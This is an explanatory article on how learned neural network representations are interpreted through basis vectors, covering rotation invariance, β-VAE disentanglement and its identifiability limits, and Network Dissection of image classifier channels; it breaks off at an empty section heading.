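# Interpreting learned representations by dimensions, concepts and examples

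## How a learned vector is explained by a set of basis vectors

A deep neural network is a sequence of simple numerical operations whose settings are learned from data. Partway through the sequence, each input has become a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding. An image classifier, for example, receives a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, each of which measures how red, green or blue one pixel is. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) divides such a classifier into an encoder, which turns the pixels into a vector of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and a head, which picks a class such as "zebra" from that vector alone. The vector must therefore contain everything the head uses about the photograph, but no one chose what each of its numbers should represent.

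The nodes of a network (a graph, such as the users of a website and the links between them) can also be represented by vectors. In BlogCatalog, a network of 10,312 bloggers, the raw description of one blogger would be a row of 10,312 zeros and ones, one for each possible link. A network embedding method replaces that row with a short vector, so that related nodes get similar vectors. *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) introduced the classic method of this kind, which adapts a procedure from language modelling. It starts at a node and repeatedly steps to a random neighbour of the current node, for a fixed number of steps. It then treats the resulting string of nodes as a sentence in which the nodes are the words. SkipGram, an algorithm for learning word vectors, goes through these walks and adjusts each node's vector to raise the predicted probability of the nodes near it, up to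 ten places before or after in these experiments. Bloggers with many neighbours in common appear near similar sets of nodes in the walks, so they end up with similar vectors even if no link joins them. When only 10% of the bloggers had topic labels, a simple classifier using these vectors, of 128 numbers each, scored 36.0 out of 100 on micro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 31.1 for the best rival method. With 90% labelled, the rival scored slightly higher.

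### Why a single coordinate usually means little

A vector can be useful even if its coordinates are hard to interpret. Perozzi and colleagues expected each Deepwalk coordinate to contribute to several social concepts, and each social phenomenon to spread over several coordinates. *DINE* (2023), which presents a method for making already trained node embeddings easier to interpret, reports that the links a single Deepwalk coordinate helps to reconstruct are hard to match to any recognisable unit of the network.

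Part of the reason is that the score Deepwalk optimises depends on a node's vector only through inner products, which are found by multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. Rotating all the vectors together about the origin leaves every inner product unchanged, since (Qu)·(Qv) = u·v for any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, with or without a reflection). The rotated vectors therefore get the same score, even though their coordinates differ. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves the same point for a class of prediction models with embedded inputs, and concludes that interpretation should rely on structural relationships rather than coordinate values. Distances, for instance, stay the same under any rotation. In *Interpreting Node Embedding Distances Through n-order Proximity Neighbourhoods*, Shakespeare and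 Roth (2024) studied distances instead of coordinates, testing how well the distance between two music artists in an embedding reflects their closeness in the original network. Of the four methods they compared, including Deepwalk, a plain matrix factorisation did best.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied image classifiers. They collected the images that gave the highest values on a single unit (a coordinate of a layer), and then the images that lay farthest along a random direction. Each set had an evident theme, such as handwritten digits sharing a certain stroke. From this they concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole and not in its units. But they compared the sets by looking at them, which is a weak test, because where similar images lie close together, the extreme images along almost any direction will resemble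 one another.

We also have reason to expect the axes of such a model to matter, because most neural networks apply a function to each coordinate separately between layers, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which the function leaves unchanged. The choice of axes therefore changes the computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls axes that the architecture sets apart in this way a "privileged basis".

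The choice of axes affects how closely the units of separately trained models match. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) took image classifiers that shared a design but started training from different random settings, paired their units one to one, and measured how well the pairs agreed. They then randomly rotated one model's axes and repeated the matching. For the classifier ResNet18, agreement ranged across the layers from 0.20 to 0.72 with the original axes and from 0.15 to 0.58 with the rotated ones. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would not have lowered agreement. The effect is much smaller in language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared one language model with twelve others and found a mean agreement of 0.27 with the original axes and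 0.25 after a random rotation, with a drop in every pair. Agreement was far higher than either figure when the rotation was chosen to maximise it.

None of this makes a coordinate interpretable because, as de Varda and colleagues point out, an axis can carry more information than a random direction and still respond to several unrelated things.

### One vector, three descriptions

If the numbers in a vector do not explain it, one can try to rewrite the vector in terms of other vectors that people do understand. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, a review of attacks that fool a model with tiny changes to its input, put this scheme into one line:

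zᵢ = Σₖ pᵢₖ bₖ

Here zᵢ is the representation of input i, a vector with D coordinates. Each of the K basis vectors bₖ also has D coordinates, and people already know its meaning. Σₖ means adding up the terms for k = 1 to K. The coefficient pᵢₖ is the amount of bₖ in zᵢ. Every input uses the same basis vectors with its own coefficients.

Mathematicians use "basis" more strictly, for a set of vectors that can be combined to build every vector in the space in exactly one way. The basis of an explanation may not meet this definition. If K is smaller than D, the sum will usually leave out part of the vector, called the residual. If K is larger than D, there is more than one way to build the same vector.

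Liu and colleagues sort the existing methods by what a basis vector stands for:

- In dimension-wise interpretation each coordinate has a meaning of its own, as in the word vectors of Word2Sense, or a block of coordinates, called a segment, carries one meaning jointly.
- In concept-wise interpretation each basis vector stands for a concept that people can name, such as "striped" or a community in a network.
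- In example-wise interpretation each basis vector matches a data instance or a part of one, such as a node or a region of an image, which then serves as a prototype.

A two-dimensional example shows how these differ. Suppose the encoder turns a photograph into the vector (3, 1). Suppose also that "striped" lies along the direction (1, 1) and "outdoors" along (1, −1), and that two stored photographs, A and B, have the vectors (4, 0) and (2, 2).

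| Kind of basis | Basis vectors | The sum | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension-wise | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3×(1, 0) + 1×(0, 1) | 3 of whatever coordinate one means, 1 of coordinate two |
| Concept-wise | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2×(1, 1) + 1×(1, −1) | 2 of "striped", 1 of "outdoors" |
| Example-wise | (4, 0) and (2, 2) | ½×(4, 0) + ½×(2, 2) | half photograph A, half photograph B |

All three sums equal (3, 1) exactly, so the arithmetic alone is no reason to prefer one of them. A sum becomes an explanation when its labels are true of the data, for example when photographs with a high coefficient on (1, 1) really are striped. In the dimension-wise row, the decomposition is trivial because the coefficients are the coordinates, and all the effort goes into obtaining meaningful coordinates.

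Moving from one row to another is a change of basis. For any vector (x, y), the coefficients on the two concept directions are (x + y)/2 and (x − y)/2, so (3, 1) has coefficients 2 and 1. On the two photographs, the coefficients are (x − y)/4 and y/2, so (3, 1) has coefficients 1/2 and 1/2. The vector stays the same, and one can always convert back, so no information is lost.

Coefficients and similarities are easily confused. The vector (3, 1) is half of photograph A plus half of photograph B, but its inner product with A is 12 and with B is 8. Inner products and coefficients are guaranteed to agree only when the basis vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. A method that reports the "strength" of a concept in a vector may well be reporting a similarity, in which case the strengths cannot be used as coefficients to rebuild the vector.

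### When there are more basis vectors than coordinates

Add the direction (1, 1) to the two plain axes, so that there are three basis vectors for two coordinates. Now for any number t whatever,

(3, 1) = (3 − t)×(1, 0) + (1 − t)×(0, 1) + t×(1, 1).

With t = 0 this is the plain description. With t = 1 it is 2×(1, 0) + 1×(1, 1), and with t = ½ it uses all three vectors. *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) states that when a dictionary has more vectors than coordinates, every vector has infinitely many descriptions. The description is unique only within a linearly independent selection, in which no member is a combination of the others. So if somebody reports that the photograph contains "1 of striped", readers can't interpret the figure without knowing what rule fixed t.

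People accept this problem because there are far more nameable concepts than coordinates, and the model may also have more features than coordinates, stored along overlapping directions (superposition). They then need a rule for choosing among the descriptions. One common rule is non-negativity, which means that no coefficient may be below zero. In the example, this limits t to the range from 0 to 1 and rules out descriptions that include terms such as "minus two of outdoors". Another is sparsity, a preference for descriptions in which most coefficients are zero. Here t = 0, t = 1 and t = 3 each use two basis vectors, so they tie on the number of nonzero coefficients. The usual alternative to counting is to minimise the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. That sum is 4 at t = 0, 3 at t = 1 and 5 at t = 3. It is lowest at t = 1, which gives the description 2×(1, 0) + 1×(1, 1).

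Under some conditions, the sparsest description is unique without any further rule. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states the condition using the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent. A description that uses fewer vectors than half the spark is the only sparsest one. The three vectors above have spark 3, so the guarantee covers only descriptions with a single vector, such as (2, 2) = 2×(1, 1). It does not cover (3, 1), which needs two vectors. The spark of an oversized dictionary is at most the number of coordinates plus one, so for vectors with 512 coordinates, the guarantee can cover descriptions of at most 256 vectors. If two vectors in the dictionary are parallel, the spark is 2 and the guarantee does not cover even single-vector descriptions.

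Such rules can also reduce accuracy. Suppose we require a vector to be a mixture of photographs A and B, with non-negative coefficients that add up to one. The vector (1, 3) equals −½×(4, 0) + 1½×(2, 2), which breaks the rule because one coefficient is negative. The closest permitted mixture is photograph B alone, which is easier to read but leaves a residual of (−1, 1).

### Fitting a basis afterwards or training for one

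Liu, Feng and Hu, in *Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks*, distinguish post hoc interpretation, which explains an existing model, from interpretable modelling, which builds interpretability into the model's structure or training. Post hoc interpretation takes the learned vector zᵢ as given and looks for basis vectors and coefficients that fit it, while interpretable modelling changes zᵢ itself so that a readable basis fits. Post hoc interpretation does not affect the model's performance, but the vectors may have no simple description. Interpretable modelling ensures that the description has the intended form, though not necessarily that it is meaningful. Liu, Feng and Hu also consider it still extremely hard to make a transparent model that performs as well as the best models.

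Rotation changes a learned representation about as little as any post hoc method can. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied one to CLIP, a model that gives images and texts vectors in a shared space. They stacked the image vectors into a matrix and approximated it as UDVᵀ, using the singular value decomposition. The columns of V are directions at right angles to one another, and UD holds each image's coefficients on them. These directions fit the data well but seldom correspond to anything a person would name. They can be rotated without worsening the fit, because (UDR)(VR)ᵀ = UDVᵀ for any rotation R. Zhao and colleagues chose R by the Varimax criterion, which pushes each coefficient towards either a large value or zero. They proved that this picks out a single set of directions, up to order and sign, if the amounts of the different concepts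 vary independently and have heavy-tailed distributions. Independence is unlikely to hold in photographs, where saddles tend to appear with horses. But they first checked whether the vectors had preferred directions, and found clear ones for ImageNet photographs and none for images of pure noise.

### What to ask of any such explanation

The sum of the basis vectors may not fully reproduce the learned vector. Zhao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which descriptions from a sparse set of words are readable but lose a substantial part of the vector, while the unrotated factorisation keeps nearly all of it but is hard to read. If the residual is large, it may contain exactly the information the model relied on.

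The meanings of basis vectors sometimes come from labels that people gave the data beforehand, and sometimes from a researcher who looks at the top images for a direction and thinks of a name. Names found afterwards deserve less trust, because people can easily name even random directions, as the rows of pictures in the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues show. If another training run, another rotation or a slightly different dictionary would have given a different basis, the explanation describes one choice among many, and the researcher should defend that choice.

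*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a word intrusion test for word vectors rotated towards readable axes. People see the top words of one coordinate mixed with a word that doesn't belong, and try to spot the intruder. This measures whether the coordinate is coherent to a reader, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. Zhao and colleagues removed the directions they had identified as background from the vectors of a dataset with misleading backgrounds, and accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose by 22.6%. A change of that size is evidence that the predictions had depended on those directions, which a list of well-matched words or pictures could not establish.

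## β-VAE: one image factor per coordinate

Dimension-wise interpretation needs a model whose coordinates mean something. For images, the obvious candidates are factors of variation, meaning whatever differs from one picture to the next, such as an object's position, size or colour. A representation is disentangled if it encodes separate factors in separate coordinates. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) tried to learn such a representation from unlabelled images by adding a single number to the training objective of an existing kind of model, the variational autoencoder (VAE).

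### From image to noisy code and back

A VAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For each coordinate of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model draws the coordinate's value at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and the decoder turns the resulting code z back into an image. Because the draws vary, the decoder has to produce roughly the right image from any code near the mean. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the means as the image's representation.

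Training maximises the following quantity:

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the original image x accurately. p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to x given the code z, and E averages over the random draws of z.

The second term is a penalty. q(z|x) is the distribution from which the model draws the code for image x. p(z), called the prior, is a fixed distribution in which every coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of the others. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the first distribution is from the second. For bell curves it comes to

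D = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds no penalty, but it is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. A coordinate with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 gives the decoder a fairly exact value and adds a penalty of about 2.3. In effect, the model incurs a larger penalty for passing more information to the decoder. *Learning in Factored Domains with Information-Constrained Visual Representations* (2023) accordingly describes β as a weight on the informational complexity of the code. With β = 1, the model is an ordinary VAE.

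*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) splits the average penalty into two parts: the amount of information the code carries about the image, and the distance between the prior and the distribution of codes across all images. The prior's coordinates are independent, so a large β pushes the code's coordinates towards independence by penalising the second part more heavily. It also penalises the first part more heavily, so the code loses details that affect few pixels and reconstructions blur.

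Higgins and colleagues found that if β is too high, the code can no longer hold all the factors, so several end up in one coordinate and the code becomes entangled again. The right β depends on the data and the model. They used 4 for simple shapes, 5 for chairs and 250 for photographs of celebrities.

### Turning a chair with one number

To find out what a coordinate does, researchers can encode an image, change that coordinate in steps while holding the others fixed, and decode each result. They call this a latent traversal. On a dataset of 3D chair models, one coordinate of the β-VAE turned the chair around its vertical axis, another changed its width and a third changed the style of its legs. The ordinary VAE mixed width with leg style. InfoGAN, a rival method, captured either rotation or width in its continuous coordinate, but never both in one model, and it did not capture leg style.

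The β-VAE decoder could also draw an armchair on the round base of an office chair, although the dataset contains no such chair. This is good evidence that the model can vary legs and seat separately. Because a traversal is an intervention, it is a stronger test than looking at the images with the highest values. But it tests only the decoder, so it does not show that the encoder changes just one coordinate when a real chair gets wider. People also still have to look at the pictures and name what changed.

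A factor does not always fit into one coordinate. On the dataset of simple shapes, the β-VAE used two coordinates for rotation, which seem to hold the sine and cosine of the angle. These two coordinates form a small segment that emerged during training, whereas Polysemous Deepwalk, a node embedding method, assigns blocks of coordinates by design.

### Scoring disentanglement

Higgins and colleagues also wanted a number to compare models with. Their metric needs a dataset whose factors are known, and works as follows:

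1. Pick a factor, such as scale.
2. Generate many pairs of images that agree in scale and vary at random in everything else.
3. Encode both images of each pair, take the absolute difference in every coordinate, and average these differences over the pairs.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell from the averaged differences which factor the pairs had in common. Its accuracy is the score.

If a single coordinate encodes scale, its average difference will be close to zero, which makes classification easy. The test data were 737,280 images of a heart, an oval or a square, in every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. The classifier chose among four factors, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

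| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
| DC-IGN, trained with partial labels | 99.3% |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1% |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | 42.0% |

PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the pixels vary most, and ICA looks for directions along which they vary independently.

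The 99.2% figure describes the better runs. Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to remove runs in which training had failed.

Second, a code can score well on this metric without being disentangled. For example, a code might have one coordinate for each of two independent factors with equal spread. After a 30-degree rotation, each coordinate mixes both factors. If the pairs agree in the first factor, the average differences in the two coordinates are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.87, and if they agree in the second, the ratio is reversed. A linear classifier can easily tell these patterns apart, so the score stays near 100%.

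The mutual information gap (MIG) is stricter. For each factor, it measures how much information every coordinate carries about that factor and subtracts the second-highest amount from the highest. Rotation spreads a factor over two coordinates and so shrinks the gap. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) trained β-VAEs on the same shapes, and the models averaged 82% on the original metric but only 0.11 out of 1 on the MIG. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also reports that the metrics do not always agree on which representations are disentangled.

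### Why images alone cannot fix the axes

Higgins and colleagues noted that independent coordinates need not each match one image factor. Locatello and colleagues developed this point into an impossibility theorem, and bell curves illustrate the idea.

Suppose that pictures differ in two factors, size a and brightness b, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and independent of the other. The density of a pair (a, b) is proportional to exp(−(a² + b²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

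u = (a + b)/√2, v = (b − a)/√2

Since u² + v² = a² + b², the new coordinates are also independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One model can draw a and b and render the picture from them. Another can draw u and v, then compute a = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2 before rendering. Each coordinate controls one factor in the first model but changes both size and brightness in the second. Both models produce exactly the same images equally often, so we can't determine from any number of images which model is the true one.

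The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. The proof stretches each factor separately until it follows a bell curve, applies a rotation that mixes all of them, and then undoes the stretching. The result has the same distribution as the original factors, but almost everywhere each new coordinate depends on every old one. There are infinitely many such mixtures. The Varimax rotation of CLIP vectors described earlier avoids the problem because it allows only rotations, without the stretching, and assumes factors with heavy tails.

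Under the theorem, a method could still find the right axes on some dataset, but only if it has a built-in preference that happens to suit the data, because the images' distribution alone doesn't determine the axes. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues then tested existing methods in practice. They took β-VAE and five related methods, each at six strengths of regularisation (for β-VAE, six values of β), and trained each setting on each of seven datasets with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in a training run. They scored the resulting 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and ten coordinates, on six metrics.

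On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and the method and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed, which therefore mattered slightly more than the choice of method. In many cases, a run with a bad setting and a lucky seed scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

This is a problem because the metrics that identify good runs require the true factors, which an unsupervised method is supposed to do without. Locatello and colleagues tested substitutes that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, and found no consistent relation to disentanglement. They also tried reusing settings that had scored best with one seed. These matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and metric stayed the same, but in only 54.9%, hardly better than chance, when both changed. Even with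 the best setting, one still can't tell which seeds give good runs.

Higgins and colleagues suggested choosing β by looking at traversals when there are no labels. That may well work, but the missing information then comes from a person who already knows what the factors should be.

Two further findings weaken the case for these methods. Stronger regularisation generally made the noisy codes less correlated, as intended, but it made the means, which people use as the representation, more correlated. The one exception was a method that directly penalises correlation between the means. Classifiers also did not reliably need fewer labelled examples when the representation had a higher disentanglement score. Locatello and colleagues warn against reading too much into this last result, because few of their models were well disentangled.

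### The axes that the noise prefers

β-VAEs line up with the factors quite often, even though the theorem suggests they should hardly ever do so, because nothing in the data favours one rotation of the code over another. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this alignment to a simplification in the encoder. The encoder outputs one σ per coordinate and no correlations between coordinates, so the noise around a code can be stretched along the axes but never at an angle to them. People adopted this "diagonal" form to make the computation easier, but it also means that rotating the code changes the training objective.

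Their example uses a decoder that turns a code (x, y) into three pixels, 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in the code then adds an expected squared error of

50σx² + 3σy²

because 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. The KL penalty charges for precision through −log σ², so a fixed penalty fixes the product of σx and σy. If that product is 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5, which the model reaches by coding x much more precisely than y. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees and let the decoder undo the rotation. Without noise the pictures would be the same as before. With noise the error becomes 30.5σx² + 22.5σy², and its minimum is 52.4. Training therefore favours the original axes. The best rotation of all brings the error down to about 23.2, and there the two coordinates change the pixels in exactly perpendicular directions.

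Rolínek and colleagues proved a local version of this for nonlinear decoders, under simplifying assumptions. When they removed the shortcut and let the encoder produce tilted noise, the disentanglement score (a variant of the MIG) on the shapes dataset fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder without noise.

However, these are the axes of PCA, which uses no information about human concepts. The noise singles out directions whose effects on the pixels are perpendicular and unequal in size. In the linear case, if two perpendicular effects are equally large, every rotation gives the same error and the axes are again arbitrary. Where β-VAE succeeds, the factors that people care about happen to have perpendicular effects of unequal size on the pixels.

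### Adding a label or a second image

Another approach is to observe something besides the image. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues assume that each data point has an auxiliary variable, such as a class label or the time of recording, and that the factors are independent given its value. They then ask whether the factors are identifiable, meaning that any model that fits the data perfectly must recover them, up to their order and a rescaling of each one.

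The rotated bell curves show why the auxiliary variable helps. Suppose that in some recordings a has variance 4 while b still has variance 1. After the 45-degree rotation, u and v have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent. A model whose factors must be independent within every recording therefore can't use u and v as its factors. The variances have to change in enough different ways. For five factors with varying means and variances, the theorem requires at least eleven suitable values of the auxiliary variable. If only the means of the bell curves change, the data still don't determine the rotation.

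Khemakhem and colleagues tested their model, iVAE, on artificial data constructed to satisfy the theorem's conditions. The data had five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, with the segment number as the auxiliary variable. The factors iVAE recovered had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a further variant failed to recover them. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists what the guarantee assumes: infinite data, an infinitely flexible model, an encoder that can represent the true distribution of codes, and training that reaches the global optimum. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew their proof for discrete data after finding an error in it.

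Labels are often unavailable, but related images are common, for example in video. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) considered pairs of images that share some factors and differ in others. If only the colour changes between two images, a disentangled code changes in one coordinate, whereas a rotated code changes in several. They proved that the factors are identifiable if one knows how many change, even without knowing which ones. The proof also requires that the set of shared factors varies enough from pair to pair, that the mapping from factors to images is smooth and invertible, and that data are unlimited.

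Their practical method, Ada-GVAE, does not require the number of factors that the two images share. For each pair, it compares the two images' distributions coordinate by coordinate and treats a coordinate as shared if the difference there is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences. It gives both images the average value in the shared coordinates, so the model has to use the remaining coordinates to store whatever differs between the images. In a study of 15,000 models on five datasets, the Ada-GVAE models were consistently more disentangled than the unsupervised ones. They were competitive even with the best unsupervised models selected using the true factors.

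The selection problem largely disappeared as well. Locatello and colleagues chose among their models by the reconstruction loss on pairs, which needs no labels. Models with a low loss also tended to be more useful, for instance when a classifier was given a factor value missing from its training set. But they made the pairs by resampling known factors, even for the dataset of real robot photographs, and left data with unobserved factors to future work.

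### Identifiability without labels

Two results from 2026 return to the case without labels or pairs. Simon and colleagues turned the perpendicular effects that Rolínek and colleagues had found in VAEs into a definition of what a factor is. Let f be the function that renders an image from the factors. They require that

(∂f/∂zᵢ)ᵀ(∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for all i ≠ j

so that a small change in one factor always moves the pixels at right angles to a small change in any other. They add a technical condition that rules out effects which appear only when several factors vary together. They also require each factor to have a bounded range and every combination of values to be possible. Under these conditions they proved that the factors are identifiable, even if they are correlated.

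The second requirement replaces independence. If size and brightness can each take any value from 0 to 1, their combinations fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond. At the diamond's tip, one coordinate is at its maximum and the other can take only one value, so the rotated axes do not allow all combinations. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers methods that assume nothing about how the factors shape the image.

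In 720 training runs on artificial data, normalising flows (invertible neural networks) fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. When Simon and colleagues added a penalty for effects that were not perpendicular, recovery was often nearly perfect, and about as good for dependent factors as for independent ones. They also repeated the test of Rolínek and colleagues, replacing the β-VAE's diagonal noise with a more flexible kind. Its average MIG fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on the shapes and from 0.23 to 0.06 on a dataset of coloured 3D objects. These results are strong evidence that independence alone does not produce disentanglement. However, the β-VAE's score on the 3D objects also depended heavily on the random seed, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across ten seeds.

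Photographs may not meet the conditions. Making a chair wider and making it larger both move its edges outwards, so the effects of the two changes on the pixels overlap and are unlikely to be perpendicular. Checking this would require knowing the true factors.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run yields the same one, up to some simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if it matches the true factors. Runs with different seeds can agree perfectly on axes that match none of the true factors, so their agreement doesn't prove that an interpretation is correct.

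They proved that the vectors in the middle of a network are nearly the same in every run, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, if the network's final outputs are the same each time and the part that computes them from the vectors roughly preserves small distances. The less that part distorts distances, the more closely the vectors match. ICA can then determine the rotation. To conclude that the resulting axes are the true factors, one must also assume that the real process that turns factors into images roughly preserves distances, and that the model reconstructs the images perfectly.

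This suggests simply training a plain autoencoder and applying ICA to its codes. On several synthetic benchmarks, Nelson and colleagues found this competitive with the best specialised methods. ICA had come last in the comparison by Higgins and colleagues, but they had applied it to raw pixels, where the factors are mixed very nonlinearly. Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to a large model trained on microscope images of cells, and separated biological differences from technical differences between batches of experiments. Nobody has a full list of the true factors for such images, so they tested whether the separation helped with data unlike the training data, and found that it improved the results substantially.

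## Network Dissection: what single channels of an image classifier detect

The training objective of a β-VAE pushes its coordinates towards separate factors, while an ordinary image classifier is trained only to pick the right class. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) nevertheless found in *Network Dissection* that many coordinates of such classifiers respond to things people can name, and they measured how closely the responses match those things.

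"Network Dissection" studied convolutional neural networks. Each layer of such a network slides a set of small filters across its input. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, a coarse map of where the filter's pattern occurs. At each position, the values of all the channels make up the representation of that patch of the image, so a channel is one coordinate of the representation, measured at many positions. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, has 256 channels in its last convolutional layer.

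### Scoring a channel against labelled pixels

Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one, Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. A pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure for one channel is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the classifier and record the channel's value at every position.
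2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. Call this region M.
4. For every concept, compare M with the region L that people labelled with that concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one, each summed over all images that have labels of the concept's category. The channel takes the name of the concept with the highest score, and it counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04. Bau and colleagues rate a whole layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts among its detectors, so five dog detectors add only one to the count.

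Suppose the dataset has 10,000 pixels, so that the channel is active on 50 of them. If "lamp" covers 80 pixels and 20 of these are active, the union has 50 + 80 − 20 = 110 pixels and the score is 20/110 ≈ 0.18. If only 6 pixels overlapped, the score would be 6/124 ≈ 0.048, and the channel would still count as a lamp detector. Chance would give an overlap of 0.4 pixels, so the channel is clearly related to lamps, but 44 of its 50 active pixels lie elsewhere. The fixed threshold is also harder to reach for common concepts. If "sky" covers 2,000 pixels, even a channel active only on sky scores at most 50/2,000 = 0.025 and fails. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the models.

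### Detectors by layer and by model

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, compared the automatic names with descriptions written by people. The model was an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Raters first confirmed which channels had a valid human description. For those channels, they then judged whether each name fitted the patches that activated the channel most strongly.

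| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| With a valid human description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colours and textures | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| – materials | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| – parts, objects and scenes | 2 | 26 | 137 | 158 | 151 |
| Human description accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection name accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

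Early layers mostly respond to colours and textures, and later layers to objects. The automatic names are also best in the last layer, though they are still much worse than the names people give.

Zhou and colleagues then compared the last convolutional layers of different models. ResNet had the largest number of unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on scenes produced more detectors than training on ImageNet's photographs of single objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. Models that learned from unlabelled images had many texture detectors and few object detectors, and one that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. The meanings of the coordinates thus depend on the training task. They depend less on the random starting weights than in a β-VAE, since AlexNets with different starting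 weights had similar numbers of detectors. However, counting detectors gives large models an advantage. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last layer to 768 channels, it detected many more concepts, although widening it further to 2,048 added few.

### Rotating the axes

Szegedy and colleagues had looked at top-activating images and concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random directions. Bau and colleagues had a score for each channel, so they could test this claim by counting the high-scoring channels.

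Network Dissection took the 256-number vectors f(x) from the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet and multiplied them by a rotation matrix Q, drawn uniformly at random from all rotations. Each coordinate of Qf(x) is a mixture of the original channels. The number of unique detectors among the 256 new coordinates was 80% lower than among the original channels. If most directions were as meaningful as the original channels, the number should have stayed about the same, even if the concepts changed.

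The rotation loses no information, since the rest of the classifier could undo it. To check that a model can also learn from rotated vectors, Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original vectors and 51.7% with rotated ones. We therefore can't tell from a classifier's accuracy whether its coordinates are readable.

Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes partway, using fractional powers Q^α with α between 0 and 1, and the count fell further the more they rotated them. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the count dropped in both.

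Some rotated coordinates still looked meaningful. The top images for one consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original head channel. This probably explains why the sets of images in the earlier study looked equally coherent.

The experiment shows that the learned axes are special, but not that they are the best. The squares of the 256 weights in each row of Q add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size and each new coordinate contains a little of nearly every channel. Even if another set of axes matched human concepts perfectly, a random rotation would almost never come near it.

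### Removing detectors from the model

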